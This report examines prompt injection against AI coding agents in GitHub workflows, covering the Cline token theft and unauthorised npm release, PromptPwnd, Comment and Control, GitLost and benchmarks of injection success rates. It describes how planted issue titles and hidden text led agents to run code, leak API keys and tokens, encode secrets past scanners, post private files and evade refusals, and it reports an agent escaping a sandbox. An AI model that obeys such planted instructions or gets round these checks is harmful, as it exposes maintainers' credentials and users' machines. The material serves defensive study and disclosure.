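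Cline later told Khan that requiring a maintainer's approval for production releases had reduced the exposure. The production job also did not load files from the cache. But these precautions protected only the job, so anyone who had stolen a nightly token could bypass it and publish a production release directly, as someone eventually did.

Under Meta's Rule of Two, an unsupervised agent should not combine three properties, and this agent had all of them. It read strangers' text, it could change issues, and it had access to something sensitive once the cache and the nightly tokens are counted. An assessor who looked only at the agent's token would probably have missed that access and passed the agent.

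Ana could make the same mistake. If she gives her agent a token that only reads and labels issues, she might reasonably conclude that Tidemark's publishing key is safe. But she would also have to check whether the upload job loads any files that the agent's job can alter. Such tampering doesn't appear in the project's code, so Ben could review every pull request carefully and still miss it.

### What Khan tested

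Khan tested the first stage of the attack on a copy of Cline's repository, using his own key for Claude. Claude Opus 4.5 ran his planted code in every attempt, though he doesn't say how many he made. In a later update, which the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* (2026) reproduces, he stressed that he had not conducted overt testing on Cline's own repository.

The later stages, from the cache to the publishing tokens, were a well-founded projection based on how GitHub works and how Cline had set up its jobs. Khan had already used the same cache weakness in several other disclosures, and Cline agreed in its post-mortem that an attacker could have moved from the issue-sorting job to the nightly job and its secrets. Khan acknowledges that none of the individual weaknesses was new, and Aikido Security had already published a warning about agents set up in this way.

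### Five weeks without an answer

Khan reported the problem on 1 January 2026 through GitHub's private reporting system and by email. A week later, after another researcher had tried to reach the team on Discord, he emailed a Cline developer. He sent the chief executive a direct message on 18 January. He sent his last email on 7 February and received only a ticket number in reply. He published his findings two days later, and Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes.

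The table combines Khan's and Cline's records with a reconstruction by Michael Bargury, who had earlier worked out the timeline of the Amazon Q attack. Times are in UTC.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 December 2025 | Cline adds the issue-sorting workflow |
| 1 January 2026 | Khan reports the weakness |
| 28 January | An unknown account opens an issue containing planted instructions |
| 31 January to 3 February | Cline's nightly release jobs fail in an unusual way |
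| 9 February | Khan publishes. Cline removes the workflow and starts replacing its credentials, but deletes the wrong npm token |
| 10 February | An anonymous person tells Khan that they hold working Cline credentials |
| 11 February | Cline tells Khan that it has revoked all the exposed tokens |
| 17 February, 11:26 | Someone publishes version 2.3.0 with the npm token |
| 17 February, 19:23 | Cline publishes a clean version, 2.4.0 |
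| 17 February, 19:30 | Cline marks 2.3.0 as deprecated |

Cline's fast response on 9 February suggests that the repair was easy and was delayed because nobody had read the reports or acted on them. The company later told Khan that its response time had been "unacceptable". The workflow was open to attack for 50 days, and Cline had a private report describing the problem for 39 of them.

### The token that stayed active

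On 9 February, Cline tried to replace its three publishing tokens. It replaced the two for the extension marketplaces, but on npm it deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one active. The team then looked at npm's token page for the organisation, which did not list the exposed token and showed no active ones.

Cline checked its work by looking at a list rather than testing the token itself. If Cline still had a copy of the old token, trying to log in to npm with it would have been a more direct test. Finding out which account had issued the token would also have shown whether the organisation's page was the right place to look.

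The anonymous message of 10 February gave Cline a second chance to catch the error. The sender claimed to have valid credentials for npm and OpenVSX, and Khan passed the claim on to Cline. Cline replied the next day that it had revoked everything. It had also compared every release since 21 December, including 41 versions on npm, with its source code and found no unauthorised ones.

The audit was useful, and nothing has since contradicted it, but it could only establish that nobody had published with the stolen token up to that point. It did not show that the token had stopped working, which was the issue the anonymous claim had raised. Cline admitted this after the attack, telling Khan that it should have investigated more carefully "rather than treating our rotation as complete".

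grith's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) gives a different sequence, in which Cline discovered the wrong deletion on 11 February and replaced the credentials again. (The company sells a security product for coding agents.) Cline's letters to Khan contradict this. On 11 February it still believed that every token was dead, and it reported the error only on 17 February, after someone had used the token. The difference matters because grith's version suggests that Cline caught its own mistake, when in fact the token stayed usable for eight days after the supposed clean-up.

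### What version 2.3.0 installed

In version 2.3.0, the attacker added one line to the Cline package's settings, which made npm install a second program, OpenClaw, whenever someone installed Cline. GitHub Advisory Database's *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* (2026) confirms that the rest of the package, including the Cline program itself, was identical to the previous release, and that version 2.3.0 did not affect Cline's editor extension or its JetBrains plugin.

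OpenClaw is a popular open-source AI agent that runs on its user's computer and can be given control of the terminal and files. It is legitimate software, but the people who received it hadn't asked for it.

*Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) reports that the security company StepSecurity noticed the release within 14 minutes. Its monitoring software detected that a user account had published the version by hand, without the usual record linking a release to Cline's build pipeline. Rapid detection by an outside company doesn't help users much until the publisher acts, and Cline's clean version arrived almost eight hours after the bad one. The bad release came out at 3:26 a.m. Pacific time, the time zone Cline uses in its reports, so much of the delay may be because Cline's staff were asleep.

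StepSecurity counted about 4,000 downloads, roughly what the package would get in an ordinary eight hours. *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* (Plate, 2026) gives 418,545 downloads for the 30 days up to the attack, or about 4,650 every eight hours. The attacker didn't need to attract anybody to the package, because people and automated systems were already downloading it. As with postmark-mcp, the number of downloads is not the number of victims, so the evidence doesn't support grith's headline figure of 4,000 compromised developer machines. Microsoft's threat intelligence team did see a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day, according to The Hacker News (2026).

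### Why analysts judged the harm to be low

The GitHub advisory rates the incident as low severity. Plate, of the security company Endor Labs, agrees and says the attack looked more like a prank than a serious attempt to do damage. His strongest reason is that version 2.3.0 installed OpenClaw but did not install or start its background service, so OpenClaw would not run until somebody started it.

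Likhith is much more worried, and calls OpenClaw particularly dangerous to install. Its service can run commands, use any credentials its user can use, and restart after a reboot. He also mentions a critical flaw in versions before 2026.1.29. These points concern what OpenClaw can do when it is running, whereas Plate's finding concerns what this package did. The flaw was probably irrelevant too, because the package installed the newest version of OpenClaw available on 17 February.

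Plate says that people who installed 2.3.0 don't need to replace their credentials, while Snyk recommends replacing any that were accessible on the machine. Plate is probably right, since nobody has publicly reported a stolen credential or a remotely controlled copy of OpenClaw. Somebody with production keys on the same computer might still prefer Snyk's advice, which takes about an hour to follow.

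Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, objects to the low rating altogether. An outsider had gained the ability to publish software as Cline, which Bargury considers as severe as a breach can be. Much of this disagreement disappears once the effect of version 2.3.0 is separated from the access behind it. The advisory rates the effect, and it was small. The same token would have let the attacker publish a program that searched for cloud keys, as the malicious Nx packages had done. (AWS's medium score for the compromised Amazon Q extension has the same limitation.)

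Snyk describes a worse possibility, in which an attacker publishes a malicious version of the editor extension. Cline had announced five million installations, and many editors update their extensions automatically. Until 9 February, an attacker who also had the marketplace tokens could have done this. Cline's clean-up was incomplete, but it had replaced those tokens by 17 February, so the person who published 2.3.0 could not use them to reach the extension's users, and the attack was limited to the command-line program.

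### How the attacker probably got the token

Cline's post-mortem confirms that a third party used the exposed npm token and explains how an attacker could have obtained it through the issue-sorting agent. It does not say how this third party obtained the token, and the rest of the account relies on traces that others have pieced together.

Since reporting the problem, Khan had been watching Cline's public build records for attempts to exploit it. He noticed that several nightly jobs had failed between 31 January and 3 February in a way that is rare in normal use but typical of a tool he had published to demonstrate attacks on GitHub's cache. He concluded that someone had tampered with the cache, perhaps with his tool. He called the issue-sorting agent the most obvious way in, but said he couldn't be sure.

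Bargury then searched GH Archive, helped by Raptor, a version of Claude Code adapted for security investigations. He recovered a deleted issue from 28 January whose title contained planted instructions. Whoever opened it used an account name that imitated one of GitHub's own. They closed the issue about five minutes later and changed the title to "user error", then opened and closed more test issues over the following days.

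The wording closely matched tests that Khan had run on his copy of the repository. He had used a copy to keep his tests away from Cline, but the copy was public, as he confirmed to Bargury, and anyone who followed his activity on GitHub could read the tests. Bargury concludes with high confidence that the unknown actor found the attack there. Khan has said that the account isn't his.

Khan's article probably didn't cause the theft, and it did get the workflow removed. Snyk writes that an unknown actor exploited the flaw eight days after his disclosure, which suggests that the article supplied the idea. The unauthorised release did come eight days after the article, but the suspicious issue came 12 days before it. It is fairer to criticise Khan for the public test copy than for publishing the article, although the attacker would have gained nothing from the copy in late January if Cline had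 acted on the report of 1 January.

The attack very likely followed the route Khan had projected, since the planted issue, the failed jobs and the later use of the token are consistent with it and come in the right order. But nobody has published a record of the token leaving the nightly job, or shown that the same person opened the issue, sent Khan the anonymous message and published version 2.3.0. The AI Incident Database says that the actor "reportedly" used this route, which fits the evidence better than The Hacker News's statement that Khan's projected attack was "exactly what happened".

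The motive is less clear. The day before the Cline issue, the same account had targeted a test repository that the software company New Relic had set up for bug bounty hunters. Bargury takes this, together with the choice of harmless software, as a sign that the actor was a bug hunter giving a demonstration. That would explain the restraint, but it doesn't explain very well why the actor installed an unwanted agent on strangers' computers when sending Cline proof of access would have made the same point.

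### What Cline changed

On 9 February, Cline closed the route that Khan had described by removing the agent's workflow and stopping its publishing jobs from using the shared cache. Cline told him it was working on a safer design for any future agent of this kind, with stricter limits on privileges and access to secrets.

After the unauthorised release of 17 February, which a stolen permanent token had made possible, Cline moved its npm publishing to short-lived identities based on OpenID Connect, the standard that Nx had adopted after its own attack. But Likhith and Plate both found from npm's records that Cline had already been publishing this way before the attack. Grith says that it had not, which is hard to reconcile with those records. Cline had apparently not switched off publishing with ordinary tokens. npm strongly recommends restricting this once a project has set up the new system,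 because a forgotten token otherwise still works.

The cloud breach that followed the Nx attack had shown that short-lived identities do little against an attacker who controls the workflow. Cline therefore also needed to keep the shared cache out of the nightly job.

Grith lists three further measures from the post-mortem: verification whenever Cline replaces credentials, a formal process with deadlines for handling security reports, and outside audits of the build pipeline. The first responds to the token that stayed active, and the second to the five weeks of unanswered messages.

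Khan had also advised Cline to publish its test versions under a separate identity, with tokens that could not touch the production releases. Neither Cline's letters to him nor grith's list mentions this change. It would be more disruptive than the others, because people who use the test versions would have to switch to a different package or extension. It would also be the most useful of Khan's recommendations if an attacker later found another way into the nightly job, because the attacker could use the stolen tokens only against people who had chosen to run test software.

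## Agents in GitHub workflows at several vendors, 2025 to 2026

Cline was one of many projects that let strangers start an agent inside a workflow that held secrets. In December 2025, the month Cline added its issue-sorting agent, the security company Aikido reported the same design in one of Google's repositories and at other large companies. Other researchers found it in products from Anthropic and GitHub, and in 2026 two academic teams tried to count the vulnerable workflows.

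None of these reports names a real victim. The Cline release is still the clearest sign that attackers, and not only researchers, exploit this design.

### PromptPwnd

*PromptPwnd*, by Rein Daelman of Aikido, names four products that projects were running in this way: Google's Gemini CLI, Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's AI Inference. Projects add them to a workflow as "actions", which are components that anyone can reuse. Aikido also found the pattern on GitLab, another code host.

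Daelman describes one case in full, from Google's Gemini CLI repository. A workflow there used a Gemini model to sort issues. The agent had access to a Gemini API key, a Google Cloud access token, and a GitHub token that could write to issues and pull requests.

Google gave this agent much less freedom than Cline gave its own. It had no general shell, only a few commands for printing text and for viewing, editing and commenting on issues. In Aikido's test, a planted issue still led the agent to write the Gemini key and the GitHub token into that issue's text, where anyone could have read them if the repository were public. Daelman says the cloud token could have leaked the same way.

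The workflow also passed the issue's text through environment variables, a standard precaution against older attacks in which a shell runs untrusted text as a command. This made no difference because the text still reached the model.

Aikido ran the test on a private copy of the repository with test credentials, so the test exposed none of Google's secrets. Google fixed the workflow within four days of the report. Cline left a similar report unanswered for 39 days.

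The other products had safer defaults. The actions for Claude Code and Codex normally run only when someone with write access starts them, unless a project turns that protection off. Daelman found that with it off, an attacker could almost always get Claude Code to leak a privileged GitHub token, even if the workflow did not put the attacker's text into the prompt, because Claude fetched the text itself. A Codex workflow became vulnerable only if the project had also weakened a second setting. AI Inference is not quite an agent, but a project can connect it to GitHub's MCP server, and an attacker who successfully injected a prompt could then use that server's token.

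CyberScoop's *More evidence your AI agents can be turned against you* describes this as a vulnerability affecting most major commercial AI coding apps. That is too broad, because the danger with Claude Code and Codex depended on settings that a project had changed. But projects have an understandable reason to change them, since an agent meant to sort strangers' issues is of little use if strangers can't trigger it.

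Aikido says that at least five Fortune 500 companies are affected. It doesn't name them, and CyberScoop notes that Aikido withheld some of its evidence while working with companies on repairs. Withholding details before a fix is normal, but it means outsiders can't check the number. Daelman acknowledges that only some of the workflows had a confirmed route of attack, and that some of the attacks required a collaborator's permissions.

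Aikido sells a scanner for this problem and recommends it near the top of the post, but it also published free detection rules that work without its product. Google's quick fix is good independent support for the main finding. The claim that attackers have "already begun to target" such agents has much weaker support. The real attack that Daelman discusses, a self-spreading program called Shai-Hulud 2.0, got its first credentials through a flaw in a GitHub workflow, and Daelman does not say that an AI agent was involved.

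### Comment and Control

Aonan Guan, a security engineer, had already found a similar weakness in one of Anthropic's products. He reported it in October 2025, then worked with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University to test agents from Google and GitHub. Guan published the results on 15 April 2026 in *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft*. "Comment and control" is a pun on "command and control", the servers through which attackers usually direct hijacked computers. This attack doesn't need such a server because attackers send instructions and receive stolen secrets through GitHub.

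The table combines Guan's account with SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*. The bounty is the vendor's payment for reporting the vulnerability.

| Agent | Where the planted text was | What leaked | Bounty | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review (Anthropic) | The title of a pull request | An Anthropic API key and a GitHub token | $100 | Blocked one command and changed the documentation |
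| Gemini CLI Action (Google) | An issue's title and comments | A Gemini API key | $1,337 | Added safety instructions to the prompt |
| Copilot Agent (GitHub) | Hidden text in an issue | Four credentials, including GitHub tokens | $500 | Called it a known limitation and said it was exploring further restrictions |

Anthropic's product checks pull requests for security flaws. It did not limit which tools its agent could use, and the agent inherited every secret in its environment. In Guan's demonstration, the agent posted the stolen credentials on the pull request as a security finding. Lyons (2026), in *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds*, reports that Guan first showed only that he could run commands. Anthropic asked whether the technique could also reach secrets. After Guan showed that it could, Anthropic raised the severity score from 9.3 to 9.4 out of 10.

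That score suits a badly exposed project better than a typical one. By default, GitHub does not give secrets to a workflow that runs on a pull request from an outsider's copy of the repository, so an outsider could steal credentials this way only from projects that had overridden the default. Guan acknowledges this but says such projects exist.

The Copilot test is the most informative of the three, because GitHub had added three protections on top of the model's training and instructions. It removed secrets from the environment of any command that Copilot ran, scanned Copilot's changes for secrets before uploading them, and used a firewall to restrict which sites Copilot could contact. Guan got past all three. Other programs on the same machine still held the secrets, and Copilot's commands could read them. The scanner recognised tokens by their format, so it missed them once Copilot had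 encoded them. The firewall had to allow connections to GitHub, where the attacker would collect the data.

A person had to assign the issue to Copilot for the attack to work. But GitHub's web page did not display the planted instructions, so the person would have seen only a harmless request.

A project could configure the other two agents to start as soon as someone opened a pull request or commented on an issue. Guan argues that this separates the attack from ordinary indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker waits for a user to ask about the planted material. It is still indirect prompt injection, but the attacker decides when the agent runs. If Ana's agent handles every new issue on Tidemark, someone can attack it while she and Ben are asleep.

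### How the vendors handled the reports

All three companies confirmed Guan's findings and paid for them. But when Lyons published her article in The Register on 15 April, none had issued a public advisory or a CVE (an entry in the standard public catalogue of software flaws). None answered her questions.

Guan said that some users had pinned their workflows to a vulnerable version and might never hear about the problem. Pinned workflows stay on the same version until someone changes it, and advisories are published partly to tell users when they need to do so.

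In the vendors' defence, an advisory usually identifies a safe version, and none of these changes made an agent immune to injection. But vendors can also use advisories to warn about risky settings, as AWS did in January 2026 when it published a bulletin about the build settings of four of its projects without treating CodeBuild itself as defective.

Anthropic gave some public notice by changing the product's documentation, which now warns that the action "is not hardened against prompt injection attacks" and should review only trusted pull requests. It also recommends requiring a maintainer's approval before a workflow runs for any outside contributor. This is candid and consistent with David C's advice to assume that models will sometimes be confused. However, someone who installed the action a year ago has little reason to reread its documentation. The warning also rules out one of the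 more valuable uses of a security reviewer, examining code from people the maintainers don't know.

Requiring approval would probably have stopped Guan's attack on the Anthropic product, because a maintainer could have seen the strange title. Approval is less reliable against more careful attackers. *Comment and Control* (Fendley, Liu and colleagues, 2026), an academic paper that Guan co-wrote, describes two ways around it. An attacker can hide the instructions from the person who approves the run, or submit harmless text and change it after the check.

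The product fixes were narrow. Anthropic blocked the one command Guan had used to find the secrets, but he points out that the agent could get the same information another way. He told SecurityWeek that the attack still worked in principle, though he had not attempted a full bypass of the fix. Google added instructions but left its agent's tools unchanged.

The academic paper suggests that extra defensive instructions achieve little by themselves. It describes an attack on Google's action in a workflow that already labelled the stranger's text as untrusted and allowed only a short list of commands. Fendley and colleagues disguised their instructions as a routine bug report and obtained a credential using only permitted commands. Google acknowledged and fixed that flaw too.

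GitHub was the slowest to accept its report. It first closed the case, saying that the issue was already known, that it couldn't reproduce it, and that it posed no significant risk. Guan then used Copilot's code to show that GitHub had designed the agent to keep these secrets away from commands, and GitHub reopened the case and paid him in March 2026. It still called the exposure a "previously identified architectural limitation", which means that it knew about the weakness before Guan reported it.

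*GitInject*, an academic study from June 2026, tried to get workflows running Claude and Gemini to post a GitHub token by describing the request in an issue as a security audit. Both attempts failed, and the study concludes that leading models resist direct requests for secrets better in issues than in pull requests. Guan's successful attacks therefore do not prove that a stranger can hijack any such agent at will. *GitInject* also describes a weakness in a workflow that used Codex to review pull requests. An earlier step had saved the GitHub token in a file that Codex's sandbox allowed the agent to read. The project could avoid this by not saving the token, but this simple change would not protect secrets kept elsewhere.

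### How many workflows are exposed

As of December 2025, nobody had published a count of vulnerable workflows, and the five companies Aikido had identified gave little idea of the total. Two academic teams published widely different counts in May 2026.

Fendley and colleagues built a program that traces how a stranger's text reaches an agent, works out which tools the agent can use, and then generates and refines planted text until an attack succeeds. They report that attackers could hijack 4,174 GitHub workflows, which relied on 15 widely used actions, including the official ones for Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Qwen CLI and Cursor CLI. They also found eight vulnerable templates for n8n, a platform for automating work across online services. GitHub, Google, Anthropic and the data company Snowflake paid bounties for their reports.

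Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, examined 13,392 workflows from 10,792 repositories. Their tool flagged 519, and the researchers confirmed that 496 (3.7% of the sample) were exploitable. Of these, 343 were previously unknown.

Part of the gap between 4,174 and 496 may come from what each team counted as an attack. Fendley and colleagues include attacks in which a maintainer has to start the agent, as in the Copilot case. The teams also used different methods to find and test workflows. Neither number is a reliable estimate for GitHub as a whole, but both are too high for the problem to be limited to a few careless projects.

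The 3.7% might be higher if it covered only workflows that use a language model. Wang and colleagues collected workflows by searching for 1,035 actions that appeared to involve AI, but 301 of the 1,033 they could analyse did not use a language model. They also found that only 21 of the 1,033 actions let a project control who may start them. Leaving out the 301 raises that share from 2% to at most 3%, so such controls are still rare.

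Some vulnerable workflows give an attacker little opportunity to do harm. In Wang and colleagues' main example, from OpenAI's Codex repository, any GitHub user could start an agent by opening an issue. The agent chose labels for the issue, and a separate job applied them. An attacker who influenced only the agent's answer might do no more than mislabel an issue, whereas the agent in Google's repository had cloud credentials. Neither total distinguishes between these outcomes. *Песочница Codex не удержала ИИ-агента* (Antipov, 2026), published in November on the Russian news site SecurityLab, reported that an agent had got around Codex's sandbox and extracted GitHub tokens from memory.

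Most maintainers did not reply when Wang and colleagues contacted them. The team prioritized 187 of the unknown cases and received 26 responses, and 24 cases had been accepted or fixed by publication. Some maintainers who did not reply may still have fixed their workflows, but the low response rate makes Cline's five weeks of silence look less unusual.

These counts also help in judging whether commercial interests have biased the findings. Aikido profits if companies worry about their build pipelines, and researchers who collect bounties gain from dramatic findings. University researchers also want striking results, and some of Wang's co-authors work at the AI laboratory of 360, a Chinese security company. Still, the problem's existence is well established, though its size is not, because several teams with different employers and methods found the same weakness, and vendors with an incentive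 to dispute it paid for the reports.

### GitLost

In the tests at Google, Anthropic and GitHub, the agents leaked credentials. A demonstration in July 2026 instead exposed private files, using an agent with seemingly modest permissions to read an organisation's repositories and post comments.

GitHub Agentic Workflows became available in February 2026, according to SC World's *'GitLost' prompt injection leaks private repos via GitHub Agentic Workflows*. A team describes a job in ordinary language, and an agent running on Claude or GitHub Copilot carries it out inside a workflow. Sasi Levi of Noma Security, a company that sells protection for AI agents, published the prompt injection finding on 6 July. Levi's *GitLost* describes a workflow that started when an issue was assigned. The agent read the issue's title and text, could reply with a comment, and could read other public and private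 repositories in the organisation.

The test took place in Noma's own repositories. Levi opened a public issue that looked like a request from a sales executive who had just met a customer. An automated rule assigned the issue, which started the agent. The agent read the readme files of one public and one private repository, then posted the contents of both in a public comment. The attacker needed no credentials or programming skills.

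The agent ran automatically, and no one reviewed the comment before it appeared. In the GitHub MCP leak, by contrast, the owner had to ask the agent to look at the issues and could refuse its tool calls.

GitHub had built guardrails against this kind of leak. Levi varied the wording until the agent answered instead of refusing. A real attacker could do the same, since opening another issue takes little effort, although a series of odd issues might attract a maintainer's attention.

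GitHub knew that Noma planned to publish but did not reply to The Register, according to The Next Web's *'GitLost'*. Noma had suggested a documentation note warning teams about sharing keys between repositories, but GitHub had not added it. GitHub describes Agentic Workflows as having isolation, constrained outputs and comprehensive logging. Constraining the outputs did not help in this case because the workflow allowed comments as an output.

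### Product or permissions?

The GitLost leak required an organisation to give an agent that answers strangers access to its private repositories. Noma, which calls GitLost a critical vulnerability in GitHub's product, chose that setup for its own test. Levi gives no figure for how many organisations have done the same. If Ana set up an agent to answer strangers' questions about Tidemark and gave it access only to Tidemark, a stranger could get it to post something silly but not to reveal the paid service's code.

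The permissions are therefore the most direct cause, and an organisation can correct them without waiting for GitHub. Noma's proposed remedy supports this, since its warning about shared keys is advice on configuration.

But an organisation might have a sensible reason for the wider access. Answering a customer's question may require reading code in several repositories, some of them private, and a team could easily consider permission to read and comment cautious because neither lets the agent change code. Combined with a stranger's issue, however, these permissions make up Willison's lethal trifecta. A product for teams who describe their workflows in ordinary language should probably warn them about that combination.

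GitHub could also do more than warn, because ordinary software could have prevented this leak. The Next Web says the flaw has no fix in code, but that is true only of the model's tendency to follow planted instructions. GitHub knows which repositories are private and whether an issue is public, so it could block public comments from any run that has read a private repository, or hold them until a person approves. Invariant's rule of one repository per session would have stopped the attack earlier, when the agent tried to open the second repository.

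Such a block would sometimes stop replies that revealed nothing private. For example, an agent that had checked the paid service's code could not publicly tell a customer that a fix was coming. Many teams would accept this limit, and the others could turn the block off. GitHub's guardrails show that it already thought the product should prevent these leaks, but it relied on a model to refuse, and Levi got past the refusal by rewording the request.

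Ana could get much of the benefit without waiting for a change. One agent with access only to Tidemark could answer strangers, and a second with access to both repositories could draft the harder answers in the private repository. She or Ben would then decide what to post.

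## How often agents obey injected instructions

Levi reworded a planted issue until GitHub's agent leaked private files. A demonstration like this shows that an attack can work, but not how many tries an attacker would need. Model developers and outside testers now try to measure that. Success rates in one Anthropic document from September 2026 range from zero to more than 90%, and much of the spread comes from how hard the testers attacked.

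### What a test measures

Suppose a tester copies Tidemark's repository and asks an agent to label five open issues. One issue contains an instruction to copy a fake password from the agent's settings into a public comment. When the agent finishes, a program checks whether the five labels are right and, separately, whether the password appears in a comment.

| | Password stays private | Password appears in a comment |
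|---|---|---|
| **Labels are right** | The agent did its job and resisted the attack | The attack worked, and Ana may not notice anything wrong |
| **Labels are wrong or missing** | The agent resisted but was no use to Ana | The attack worked and also disrupted the job |

The tester needs both scores because an agent that refused to read any issues would never leak the password, and would look perfectly secure if the tester counted only leaks. Some newer tests count an attack as successful only if the agent's final reply also gives the user no hint of the attack.

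A model can respond differently each time, so testers run each scenario repeatedly. Suppose they run four scenarios like this one ten times each, and the agent leaks the password three times, always in the same scenario. The attacker has succeeded in 3 of 40 attempts (7.5%) but in 1 of 4 scenarios (25%). The 7.5% figure better reflects the risk from an attacker who gets one try, while the 25% figure better reflects the risk from one who can keep trying.

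AgentDojo, published in 2024, did much to make this two-part scoring common. It combines 97 tasks in simulated email, banking, travel and chat applications with planted instructions to make 629 security tests. Researchers can add their own attacks, but it is easier to run the ones supplied, and a defence that does well against those may be of little use against others. AgentDojo has no coding tasks. Newer tests have added coding and computer use, in which an agent operates a screen as a person would, and some use attackers that improve with practice.

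### Results against known attacks

The closest thing to a common measure is a benchmark from Gray Swan, a company that runs public competitions in which people try to hijack agents. Gray Swan built it with British and American government institutes and model developers, using attacks that had worked on several models. The attacks don't change in response to the model being tested. They aim at serious harm, such as stealing or destroying data, taking over a system or making payments.

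Two system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models, include results from it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 covers 1,804 attacks, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers 1,810. The table shows the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds, averaged over coding, other tool use and computer use.

| Model | Safeguards outside the model | Success within 15 attempts |
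|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Misuse filters on, injection filters off | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Misuse filters on, injection filters off | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Misuse filters on, injection filters off | 6.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | On | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Unknown | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Not specified | 27.0% |

Attackers succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 0.1% of cases with a single attempt. Most of its failures were in computer use, where attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 4.1% of the time, compared with 0.3% in coding and 0.0% in other tool use.

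The Gemini figure comes from Anthropic's card, which reports figures between 24% and 53% for most other companies' models. A company's ranking of its competitors deserves some suspicion, but Gray Swan ran these tests, and OpenAI's own figure for GPT-6 Astra is also worse than those for the Claude models. The order is more reliable than the exact gaps because Gray Swan tested other companies' models through their public services, which may or may not have had extra protection.

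OpenAI also ran an internal test of indirect injection, in which GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining 0.21% that succeeded is about a fortieth of the 8.5% success rate in Gray Swan's test of the same model. The two results are compatible because OpenAI's figure is an average over single queries, while Gray Swan's test counts a success if any of 15 attempts gets through. OpenAI had also trained the model against GPT-Red, the automated attacker that produced the attacks in the internal test. OpenAI has dropped two older injection tests because recent models nearly always pass them.

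VentureBeat gives another example of figures that aren't comparable. One is a robustness score of 0.963, measured against known attacks in one setting. The other is a 31.5% success rate that Anthropic reported for attacks on a browser agent by an attacker that adapted as it went.

### Attackers who practise

Tests that use fixed attacks favour the defender, because real attackers can study a product for as long as they like after its release. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, using attacks adapted to each defence. Most of the defences had originally let almost no attacks through, but the adapted attacks got past most of the 12 more than 90% of the time.

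Google DeepMind had seen a milder version of this when it tested Gemini 2.0, and used what it learned to improve Gemini 2.5. In May 2025, IT Brief New Zealand reported that simple defences greatly reduced the success of basic attacks in DeepMind's tests, but worked less well against adaptive attacks.

The best public follow-up for coding agents is in Anthropic's card, where Anthropic cites Nasr and colleagues and warns that fixed tests can give a false sense of security. Anthropic used Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan, on 40 coding scenarios with 200 attempts at each. Gray Swan trains Shade on those same scenarios against earlier Claude models, then runs it unchanged against the newer ones. Anthropic published results for two versions of Shade, the second trained for longer and on more varied attacks.

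The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded. All the models had "thinking" switched on, so they reasoned before acting. The filters, which Anthropic calls probes, check a tool's results for planted instructions before the model acts on them.

| Model | Earlier attacker, no filters | Stronger attacker, no filters | Stronger attacker, filters on | Scenarios broken with filters on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
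| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.3% | 56.9% | 12.8% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.7% | 86.9% | 34.1% | 39 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.7% | 90.9% | 18.2% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.5% | 15.8% | 35 of 40 |

The second and third columns cover the same scenarios and models, with a stronger attacker in the third. Opus 5 looked more than three times as resistant as Fable 5.1 against the earlier attacker, but did much worse against the stronger one. The weaker test therefore gave the wrong ranking of the two models as well as wrong estimates of how safe they were.

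The filters blocked most attacks on three of the four models but hardly changed the number of scenarios in which the attacker eventually succeeded. For Fable 5.1, that number fell from 38 to 36. The filters therefore offer much less protection against an attacker who can make 200 attempts than against one who can make only one.

### The model behind the model

The Fable 5.1 figures need a further correction because an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, often answered instead. Anthropic's filter for dangerous cybersecurity requests sends anything it flags to Opus 4.8, and coding tasks often trigger the filter. In the test with the stronger attacker, Opus 4.8 handled about 64% of requests, including every one where the attack succeeded. By my arithmetic, the attack success rate on the requests it handled would be nearly nine in ten.

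None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. This result is encouraging but doesn't prove immunity, because the filter controlled which requests reached Fable 5.1 and may have diverted the most dangerous attacks. If Gray Swan trained the stronger attacker the same way as the earlier one, that attacker also hadn't been trained against Fable 5.1.

It makes little difference to a user which model was at fault. A safeguard meant to stop people using Claude for hacking increased the risk of hijacking, because it handed the work to a model that is easier to hijack. Anthropic says it is working on how its filters interact. It released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), so these figures describe the previous version.

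The comparison is cleaner for Sonnet 5 because none of its requests went to another model in the test with the earlier attacker. Its rate still rose from 0.3% to 19.5% when the attacker improved, and the number of scenarios broken without filters rose from 7 to 36.

### Screens and browsers

Fable 5.1 resisted injected instructions far better in computer use. Shade again made 200 attempts per scenario and succeeded in 2 of 2,800 (0.07%), with or without the filters.

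Seven months earlier, the model tested had been more vulnerable when operating a screen than when coding. VentureBeat reported from the February 2026 system card that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, without safeguards. When the same model operated a screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the attacker had got through in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. The February tests and the later ones differ too much to show a trend, but they are a good reason not to assume that coding, or any other setting, is safe, since a success rate of zero may only mean that nobody has yet built a good enough attacker for that setting.

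Anthropic tested browsing attacks on Fable 5.1 in 110 environments, with ten attempts at each. The attacks had been developed against an older model, Opus 4.7, so they did not adapt to Fable 5.1. They succeeded in 2.64% of attempts without safeguards and in none with "auto mode" on. Besides the filter that examines incoming text, auto mode adds one that examines the agent's actions before they happen.

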